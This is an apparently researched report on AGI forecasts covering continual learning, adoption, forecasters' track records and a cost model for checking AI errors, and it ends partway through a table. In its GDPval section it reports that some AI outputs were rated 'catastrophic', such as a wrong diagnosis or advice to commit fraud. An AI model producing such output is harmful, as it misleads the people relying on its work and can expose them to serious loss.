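The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that AGI was close mainly because AI models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience on the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first month but very valuable after a year, having learned the clients, the software and the boss's preferences. An AI model usually starts each task with the same abilities as before, plus whatever notes someone gives it.

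Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also said AI lacked it. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult. That would be 2035, fifteen years before the LEAP panel's median. Karpathy sounded like a sceptic because people compared him with company leaders rather than with surveyed experts.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this training would be pointless if the companies were close to an AI that learned like a person, since a person who learns well doesn't need a special course for every program.

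Companies could have other reasons for this training, though. A model that is good at Excel earns money now, even if a better learner will make the training obsolete in two years. Companies might also hope that AI trained this way will become good enough at research to help solve continual learning. Patel also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. But METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning being so close to a limit.

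Some critics think the gap between AI and human learning is only a matter of degree. Models already learn from the material they are given during a task, and each generation learns more from fewer examples. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel on many of these points.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores give this reply some support, because the two set-ups differed mainly in what Astra could remember. When it kept its earlier reasoning, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. Without that memory, it scored only 62.7% at maximum effort. A model with a good record of its own recent experience can therefore pick up a new game faster than most people. But what it learns doesn't last. An accountant's assistant has to remember in November what went wrong in March, and short games can't test whether an AI could do that.

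Patel has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030, and even in 2025 his doubts applied only to the near term. Patel (2025) expected the value of AI to jump suddenly once it could learn continually, because copies of one model could work in every job and pool what they learned. If he was right, extending today's trends would overestimate progress until continual learning is solved and underestimate it afterwards. He expected companies to release early versions of continual learning, so the change might not come all at once.

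### Work that a computer can't score

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. A model can try a mathematics problem thousands of times, and the developer can reward the attempts that succeed. No program can check a eulogy, a hiring decision or a five-year plan in this way, because good judges disagree or nobody knows the answer for years. If AI's recent gains depend on automatic checking, we can't infer from rapid progress in mathematics and programming how soon AI will match people at other kinds of work.

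OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) said the system behind them might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or how often the system failed.

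The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because mathematics in Lean is about the easiest work there is to score. The project also contains a small test of the argument. Lean could confirm that the proof was correct, but no program could check whether an explanation of it would make sense to a mathematician, and the results there were terrible. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. Claude has since made the Lean version far shorter, but length is also easy for a computer to score.

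Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws a much more optimistic conclusion. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that the proof is intellectually harder than nearly every other human field, so "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" elsewhere. He accepts that those fields also require specialised knowledge, context and know-how. Sceptics could agree with all of this and still claim that context and know-how are the hard part, because companies have no automatic way to train them.

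Astra's launch scores show a similar contrast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath test and 100% on a test of breaking into software. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. We can't conclude much from this gap alone, because test writers decide how hard each test is.

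Comparing Astra with the model it replaced is more informative. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra was about eight times better in the standard set-up. On a test of operating a computer, it went from 65.7% to 72.6% and took 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra did worse than the older model on work from 44 occupations. TNW puts the fall at roughly 80 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means the older model's work should win about 61% of direct comparisons. The evidence is mixed, because Astra gained about as many points on a separate test of long office projects. Still, someone who saw only the puzzle and mathematics scores would not have expected any decline in ordinary work.

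This seems the strongest argument for a later date, because it also explains why AI is doing so well elsewhere. It fits METR's finding that AI is weaker at tasks that call for judgement. The argument would fail if the skills models learn on scored work carried over to other work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought they carried over poorly, and told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Companies are also finding ways to score more kinds of work, for example by having one model grade another, though the result is only as good as the grader's judgement.

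How much delay this implies again depends on the milestone. Under LEAP's definition, an AI can fail up to 10% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation and still count as AGI. Work that nobody can score therefore delays AGI only if it makes up more than a tenth of some occupation's tasks and AI does it badly. Sceptics need to find only one such occupation, which is fairly easy because the definition covers every desk occupation, including school principals and diplomats.

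### Why adoption may take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they place it among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, all of which changed the world over decades (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*).

They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion. Most of what AI companies have done so far is invention. The later stages each take time, because firms have to find out what the tool is good for, change how they work and decide who is responsible when it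 fails. Factory owners similarly gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings around them.

In the presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also stresses a "big gap between models and products", and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how wide this gap can be. They also show that it can close quickly, since OpenAI's software used features that any developer can call.

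Most forecasts of general AI would not need to change even if Narayanan and Kapoor were entirely right, because only one of the seven common milestones, transformative AI, depends directly on wide use. Even LEAP's definition requires only that the AI be for sale, whether or not anyone buys it. If an AI that meets this definition goes on sale in 2035 and businesses take 30 years to reorganise around it, Karpathy's forecast of its arrival and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of its adoption would both be correct.

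For the same reason, the mathematics results hardly affect their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product shouldn't change anyone's opinion about the course of AI. They can consistently say the same of an impressive proof. They also admit that rival worldviews can each seem obviously true to those who hold them. Data on how fast firms adopt AI, and on how output and employment then change, would be a better test than any model release.

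Critics can reply that an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, whereas an AI that matches professionals at desk work could write the legal research tool, connect it to the firm's files and train the staff. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as rejecting the idea of AI as an agent in determining its own future. If AI can do much of the work of adoption, earlier technologies are a poor guide to how fast it will spread. They would remain a good guide wherever the delay comes from law, regulation or people's reluctance, which more intelligence doesn't remove.

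AI companies are an exception to slow adoption because they build the models, know how to use them and need nobody's permission. The feedback loop in AI research needs only a few companies to adopt AI, so general AI could arrive while most law firms are still deciding whether to buy earlier AI tools.

### Who gains from an early date

Company leaders have a financial interest in saying that general AI is near or already here, because it helps them raise money, recruit staff and sell products. Sceptics therefore advise people to ignore such claims. LeCun points to the "hundreds of billions" invested in the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

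The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave these experts several reasons for doubt. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which is hard to reconcile with Astra's score of 41.4% on a test of automating workflows. OpenAI also revised five of its published scores after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back within days. Two Stanford researchers suspected the company of rerunning tests until the numbers improved, while another specialist said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a release.

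A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose a company leader would announce AGI with 90% probability if it had arrived and with 80% probability if it hadn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI had arrived should raise that only to 53% after hearing the announcement. The announcement therefore deserves very little weight, but that is no reason to expect general AI later.

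Sceptics have financial interests too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to language models, and Gamble, who interviewed him, works for one of its investors. Some company statements, meanwhile, seem to go against the speaker's interest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, though a cap might protect the companies already ahead.

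Outsiders can now check many of the claims. ARC Prize ran Astra on its own games and published both scores on launch day, and anyone with enough computing power can compile the Riemann proof. Claims about unreleased models are harder to check, as Marcus complained in October, and the earliest forecasts depend on those models.

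## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of general AI for 2050, but many shorter-range predictions have come due or come true early. Over the past two years, most forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and in mathematics, as well as AI companies' revenue. The best-known predictions that overestimated AI progress came from prominent individuals, mostly people who build AI. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

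### Predictions that were too slow

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
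|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Median LEAP expert, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
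| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, and AI still passed his 2026 figure a year early.

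The programming result overstates how wrong the experts were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost five years early. But the test had only 15 questions, so 33% means five correct answers, and according to a note below the institute's post, older models had already solved three of the 15 between them. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, probably because the benchmark's problems change from quarter to quarter. Both scores are far above the experts' forecast for that time, but on a test this short each answer is worth nearly seven points.

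The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Superforecasters expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the public expected 3 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's forecast and close to the superforecasters'.

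Even people who expected AI to advance very fast underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting point gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

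The same group did well on benchmarks. It predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. It was too optimistic about a test of fixing real software faults, predicting 88% when the best model scored 80.9%. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

### A famous mathematics problem

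The largest forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a comparable open problem until about 2054. LEAP asked a similar question in August and September 2025, in a round that 277 experts answered (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

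Expectations that AI would soon solve a Millennium Problem were still low in summer 2026. The median forecast from the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the problems as "as far out of reach for AI as they are for humans".

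On 28 August, OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and they solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

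Whether the forecast event has happened depends on the question's wording. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and stresses that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. LEAP's question allowed for such collaboration. Metaculus requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so its question could stay open for years.

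A median of 2054 implies about a 2.4% chance a year, or about 4% by September 2026, if the researcher thought the problem equally likely to be solved in any year it remained open. On the same assumption, LEAP's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year. When something given a 4% chance happens once, that is only weak evidence of bad judgement. The Riemann proof two months later is harder to explain as chance, and Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who saw it coming, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

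Experts also disagreed about how soon AI would become good at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future*, from October 2025, cites two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 AI had probably matched top forecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between models and people. By that measure Cowen was nearly right, though he expected parity slightly later than it came.

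### Predictions that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage of them.

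These figures show that Hinton gave bad career advice. They are weaker evidence about his forecast that software would do better than radiologists, because a hospital can need more radiologists even when software reads some kinds of scan very well. Trials that compare software with radiologists are a better test of the forecast.

Elon Musk predicted, in the website's summary, "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025". That was wrong on any ordinary reading. Three months after the deadline, the best AI systems scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which people could solve.

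In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger counts this forecast as missed too, and few people, if any, think AI wrote 90% of the world's code in 2025. But it came true at Anthropic fairly soon afterwards. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI now generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer (2026). His remark was offhand, but by November Anthropic's official figure was above 90%.

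Todd thinks AI company leaders have been only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits this rule only if it was about Anthropic rather than all programmers, and he didn't specify which he meant. In 2025 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* stressed that the panel expected much slower progress than such leaders, who were warning of imminent superintelligence. Readers who ignored the leaders for that reason would have been badly prepared for 2026, though superintelligence has not arrived.

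The website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions by early September, and only one was correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google system did so with 35 points out of 42. The website deliberately collects the "loudest public predictions", so its 20% success rate can't be compared with the record of a panel that answers every question put to it.

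### How *AI 2027* has held up

The most detailed forecast of the period was the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote it, judged in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the pace it described, Observer reports. By August they had raised their estimate to 70% to 90% of that pace.

At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the 16 months to August 2026 covered between 11 and 14 months of the scenario, leaving the real world two to five months behind. If the pace stayed in that range, the events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The two grades also suggest that progress sped up. If both grades used the same method, events between February and August moved at roughly the scenario's full speed.

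Progress running slightly behind the scenario counts only slightly against the forecast, because the scenario followed its forecasters' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion.

A columnist in Observer argues that the forecasters also misjudged the economy, by placing the disruption at the end of 2026 when it was already building up unevenly. The columnist's main evidence is that 5.7% of recent US graduates were unemployed at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% of American workers overall. This is weak evidence because many economists blame high interest rates for graduate unemployment, as Chivers (2026) notes in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*. The columnist gives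 the forecasters more credit for expecting AI agents to succeed unevenly. Agents have transformed coding, but OpenAI's attempt to let people shop through its chatbot had underwhelming results.

### Why so many forecasts were low

Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. One was that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. Over two years, it grows 11-fold on the old trend and 64-fold on the new one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time halfway between the two, 5.5 months, expects 21-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of three if the faster trend continues.

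LEAP's experts seem to have relied almost entirely on the old trend. To get from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, the rate METR published in March 2025. Doubling every four months would take it to 6.4 hours. Todd forecast six hours, and in October that forecast still looked about right.

His other mistake was to treat every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step. When a score grows by a constant factor, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so AI can do very badly on a test one year and nearly complete it the next. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in the first four months, someone who adds two points every four months will expect 12% after 20 months. If the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64%.

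Scores can't keep doubling until they reach 100%, and people can overcorrect. Some of the forecasters who were too optimistic about the software-fault test had argued that scores rise quickly once they start climbing. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. That is encouraging, but it rests on less than a year of results.

### From these scores to dates for general AI

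Experts' forecasts were too late for nearly everything. This is some evidence that their date of 2050 for AGI is also too late, but weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests.

FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics or programming, and companies improved their models at both with much the same methods over the same two years. Anyone who underestimated those methods would have got all four questions wrong, so the four misses are little more evidence than one would be. The revenue question isn't fully independent of them either, because coding tools bring in much of the money.

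*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* covers 38 questions from another tournament, all resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, and both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. So forecasters don't underestimate every technology, and it isn't settled whether experts forecast AI better than superforecasters.

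All of this concerns tests, which are a poor guide to how well AI does real jobs. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a smaller extent, economic indicators. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Revenue is an exception because customers pay for usefulness rather than test scores, and they have paid far more than almost anyone predicted.

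Forecasters deserve only modest credit for being right about GDP and employment, because a prediction that the economy will look much the same in 18 months is nearly always correct. The forecasts that matter run to 2030. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. All the groups thought that moderate progress in AI would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. An effect that small would be hard to spot in the yearly figures, so we can't tell from the lack of visible change so far whether AI is progressing moderately or faster.

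The AGI date depends heavily on which track record is used to correct it. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in about a fifth of that time. If the LEAP panel's forecast of 24 years until AGI were shortened by the same factor, AGI would arrive in 2031. If the panel judges AGI as well as forecasters have judged GDP, the date stays at 2050. The first correction is probably too large, because the panellists gave their date in spring 2026, when they could already allow for many of these misses. However, they had only just begun to see how fast AI was improving at mathematics, and their next forecasts will show how much that changed their minds.

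## How can a practitioner work out whether AI help is worth its errors?

An accountant deciding whether to use today's AI for a report due on Friday has to compare the time and money the report would take with and without AI, along with the harm from any mistakes. She couldn't make that decision from a forecast of when general AI will arrive, even a perfect one.

Without AI, the cost is her working time, plus the chance of an unnoticed error multiplied by the loss it would cause. With AI, it is the time for instructions and checking, plus repairs for the errors she catches and losses from those she misses. Written as formulas:

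cost by hand = H + p × L

cost with AI = I + C + e × d × R + e × (1 − d) × L

H is the time the work takes by hand, and I, C and R are the times spent instructing the AI, checking its output and repairing it. L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, p is the chance that she makes such an error herself, and e is the share of AI outputs with an error that matters. d, the detection rate, is the share of those errors she catches. She can measure the times and the loss all in hours or all in money.

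### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A report takes 4 hours by hand, with a 2% chance of an unnoticed error. With AI, instructing the model takes half an hour and checking the result takes an hour. The AI gets 30% of reports wrong. Repairing a report takes 2 hours, and a missed error leads to 20 hours of lost time. An expert catches 80% of the AI's errors and a novice catches 40%.

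| Average hours per report | By hand | AI, checked by the expert | AI, checked by the novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, or instructing and checking | 4.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Repairs | None | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Loss from missed errors | 0.40 | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| Total | 4.40 | 3.18 | 5.34 |

The expert should use AI and the novice shouldn't, even though both have the same model with the same error rate. The novice may well think he should use it, too. He spends only 1.74 hours at his desk per report, compared with the expert's 1.98, because he finds fewer errors to repair. The errors he misses cause losses later, perhaps for someone else, so a timesheet would make him look more productive than the expert.

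The result also depends on how much a missed error costs. AI and handwork cost the same when

L = (H − I − C − e × d × R) / (e × (1 − d) − p)

The expert gains from AI when a missed error loses them less than about 50 hours (2.02 / 0.04), and the novice when it loses them less than about 14 hours (2.26 / 0.16).

Checking is worthwhile only if the errors it catches would lose more time than the check itself, which takes an hour plus repairs. In this example, the expert should send the AI's report out unchecked if a missed error would lose less than about 6 hours, and the novice if it would lose less than about 10. Most people use a rough translation of a restaurant menu without checking it, though few would do the same with a report for a client.

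When errors cause large losses, checking the AI's work more thoroughly may be better than giving up on AI. Suppose a second hour of checking raises the expert's detection rate to 95%. Only 1.5% of her AI-assisted reports would then go out with an error, compared with 2% of those she writes by hand. Once the AI-assisted reports have the lower error rate, a larger loss per error strengthens the case for using AI. With these numbers, anyone who catches more than 93% of the AI's errors makes fewer mistakes with AI than without it.

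The example unfairly assumes that the novice works as fast and as accurately by hand as the expert. If the report would take him 6 hours by hand with a 5% chance of an unnoticed error, his expected total would be 7 hours including the time lost to errors, and AI would be the better choice even with his poor checking. Better still, he could ask the expert to check the AI's draft.

A more accurate model helps the novice more than the expert. Halving the AI's error rate to 15% would cut the novice's expected time from 5.34 hours to 3.42 and the expert's from 3.18 to 2.34, if both still caught the same share of errors. They might catch a smaller share, because the remaining errors could be harder to spot and people may check less carefully when they rarely find anything.

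### What the formula leaves out

An error does more damage when it repeats. If the report contains a spreadsheet that the accountant reuses for ten clients, one missed error could waste 200 hours instead of 20. Counting that risk, the work would take the expert an average of 14 hours with AI and 8 by hand, because her own errors would repeat too. But one check now protects ten clients, so a second hour of checking brings the average with AI down to about 6 hours. A firm whose staff all use the same model has a related problem. Different people tend to make different mistakes, while one model may put the same mistake into every report that week. The firm may find that much harder to survive than the same number of scattered errors.

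L should include harm to other people, which is easy to leave out, because the person who saves the time is often not the one who bears the loss. Suppose a mistake takes the accountant 5 hours of apologies and corrections, and takes her client another 55. If she counts only her own loss, the expected total is 2.3 hours with AI and 4.1 by hand. If she also counts her client's loss, the total is 5.6 hours with AI and 5.2 by hand, so doing the work by hand is slightly better.

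Regular use of AI could also lower the detection rate, because someone who stops writing reports may get worse at noticing what is wrong with them. A single week's calculation won't show this decline. In the example, with a loss of 20 hours, AI stops being worthwhile once the detection rate falls below 57%. A trainee who has never written a report without AI may not reach 57% in the first place.

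Two other omissions make AI look worse than it is. The formula treats a correct AI report and a correct handwritten one as equally good, but the AI's version may be clearer or cover more cases. If that were worth an hour to the novice, his total would fall to 4.34 hours, just below the total by hand. The formula also assumes that the job would otherwise be done by hand, but people use AI for jobs they would never have done themselves, such as comparing every contract from the last ten years. The 4 hours by hand are irrelevant there. Such a job is worth doing with AI if the result is worth more than the expert's total of 3.18 hours, and quite often it isn't.

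### Getting the numbers from one's own work

The times are the easiest inputs to measure. A practitioner can take the next 40 tasks of one kind and toss a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, so that the easy ones don't all end up in one group. Timing the work with a clock is more reliable than estimating, since people in METR's study overestimated how much AI was helping them. Time spent investigating a suspected error that turns out not to exist counts as checking time.

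A practitioner should count errors per finished piece of work, because error rates per statement look much lower. If each statement in a report is 99% likely to be right and the report makes 30 of them, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that 6.2% of GPT-5.2's answers in an OpenAI test contained at least one error, and that the rate for individual claims was significantly lower. OpenAI used other AI models to find those errors, so the 6.2% also depends on how well those models detect errors.

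The detection rate is the hardest input to measure, because nobody can count the errors they have missed. A practitioner can plant known errors in some outputs and see how many the checker finds, or have two people check the same outputs separately. Suppose the accountant finds errors in 12 of 50 AI reports, a colleague finds errors in 10, and 8 reports are on both lists. She caught 8 of her colleague's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If her 12 are 80% of the total, there are 15 faulty reports, an error rate of 30%. Together they have found 14, so about one is still undiscovered. This method assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If both overlook the same subtle errors, the true detection rate is lower than this estimate and the AI's error rate is higher.

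Eight out of ten also comes from a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, and at a loss of 20 hours she needs at least 57%, so she can't yet be sure that AI is worth using. Rare errors are even harder to measure. Someone who finds no mistakes in 50 of her own reports could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. Old complaints and corrections are a better guide than any sample she could collect in a month.

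A practitioner needs only enough precision to make the decision. For example, if the chance of missing an error in handwork is 6% rather than zero, the expected time for handwork rises from 4 hours to 5.2, but the expert still saves time by using AI and the novice still loses it. When a new model comes out, she has to measure again how often the AI makes errors and how often she catches them, but her figures for handwork and for the time lost to a missed error still apply.

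### GDPval: the same sum for 44 occupations

OpenAI published a calculation of this kind for professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the largely digital occupations with the highest total wages, including lawyers, nurses and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other specialists reviewed each task about five times. One task, reproduced on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled.

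For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The AI's work was not fully anonymous, because it had recognisable patterns and Grok's output sometimes included the model's name. Two professionals who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 39%. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times as fast and as cheaply as experts, but noted that this excluded human oversight.

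Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when someone does check. They assumed that a professional lets the AI try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

average time = M + review time + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's running time, which was four or five minutes for GPT-5, and w is its win rate against the human expert, which was about 0.39. The tasks took people 404 minutes on average, by their own estimates, and a review took 109. If a professional checks GPT-5's work and redoes the 61% of tasks it fails, the average time per task is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person before review, but only 1.12 times as fast once review and rework were included.

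Running GPT-5 also cost far less than the review, at about 76 cents a task compared with $86. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman arguing that customers should look at the price per completed task instead of the price of the text a model produces. By that measure, a more expensive model that gets the work right the first time can easily be cheaper than one that needs many retries and corrections.

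In terms of the accountant's formula, GDPval assumes that the reviewer catches every error, that instructions take no time, and that every repair means starting again. A detection rate of 100% removes the loss from missed errors, which makes AI look better than it is. The assumption about repairs makes AI look worse than it is.

Work that loses a comparison is often still usable. When other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings they preferred the AI's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were "catastrophic", the rating for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Because GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use, and about one piece in 55 was dangerous.

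Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimated savings leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Suppose reviewers miss a fifth of these mistakes. GPT-5 saved 44 minutes a task, so the mistakes would cancel the whole saving if each one that reviewers missed did harm equal to about 200 hours of work. A catastrophic mistake in nursing might typically do that much harm, but one in bookkeeping would do so only in extreme cases. The calculation also leaves out people's bad work and the time supervisors spend checking it, and counting these would favor AI.

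The review time is uncertain too. GDPval's graders were seeing each task for the first time, and someone who assigned the task may check the answer faster because they already know what it should contain. But the graders also had a human expert's version to compare with the AI's, which probably made errors easier to spot.

### The latest scores

The share of GDPval tasks on which AI wins or ties has more than doubled since GPT-5. The Decoder reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. The table's speed-ups for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 assume the same review and running times as for GPT-5.

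| Model | Win rate | Speed-up after review and redoing failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87x |
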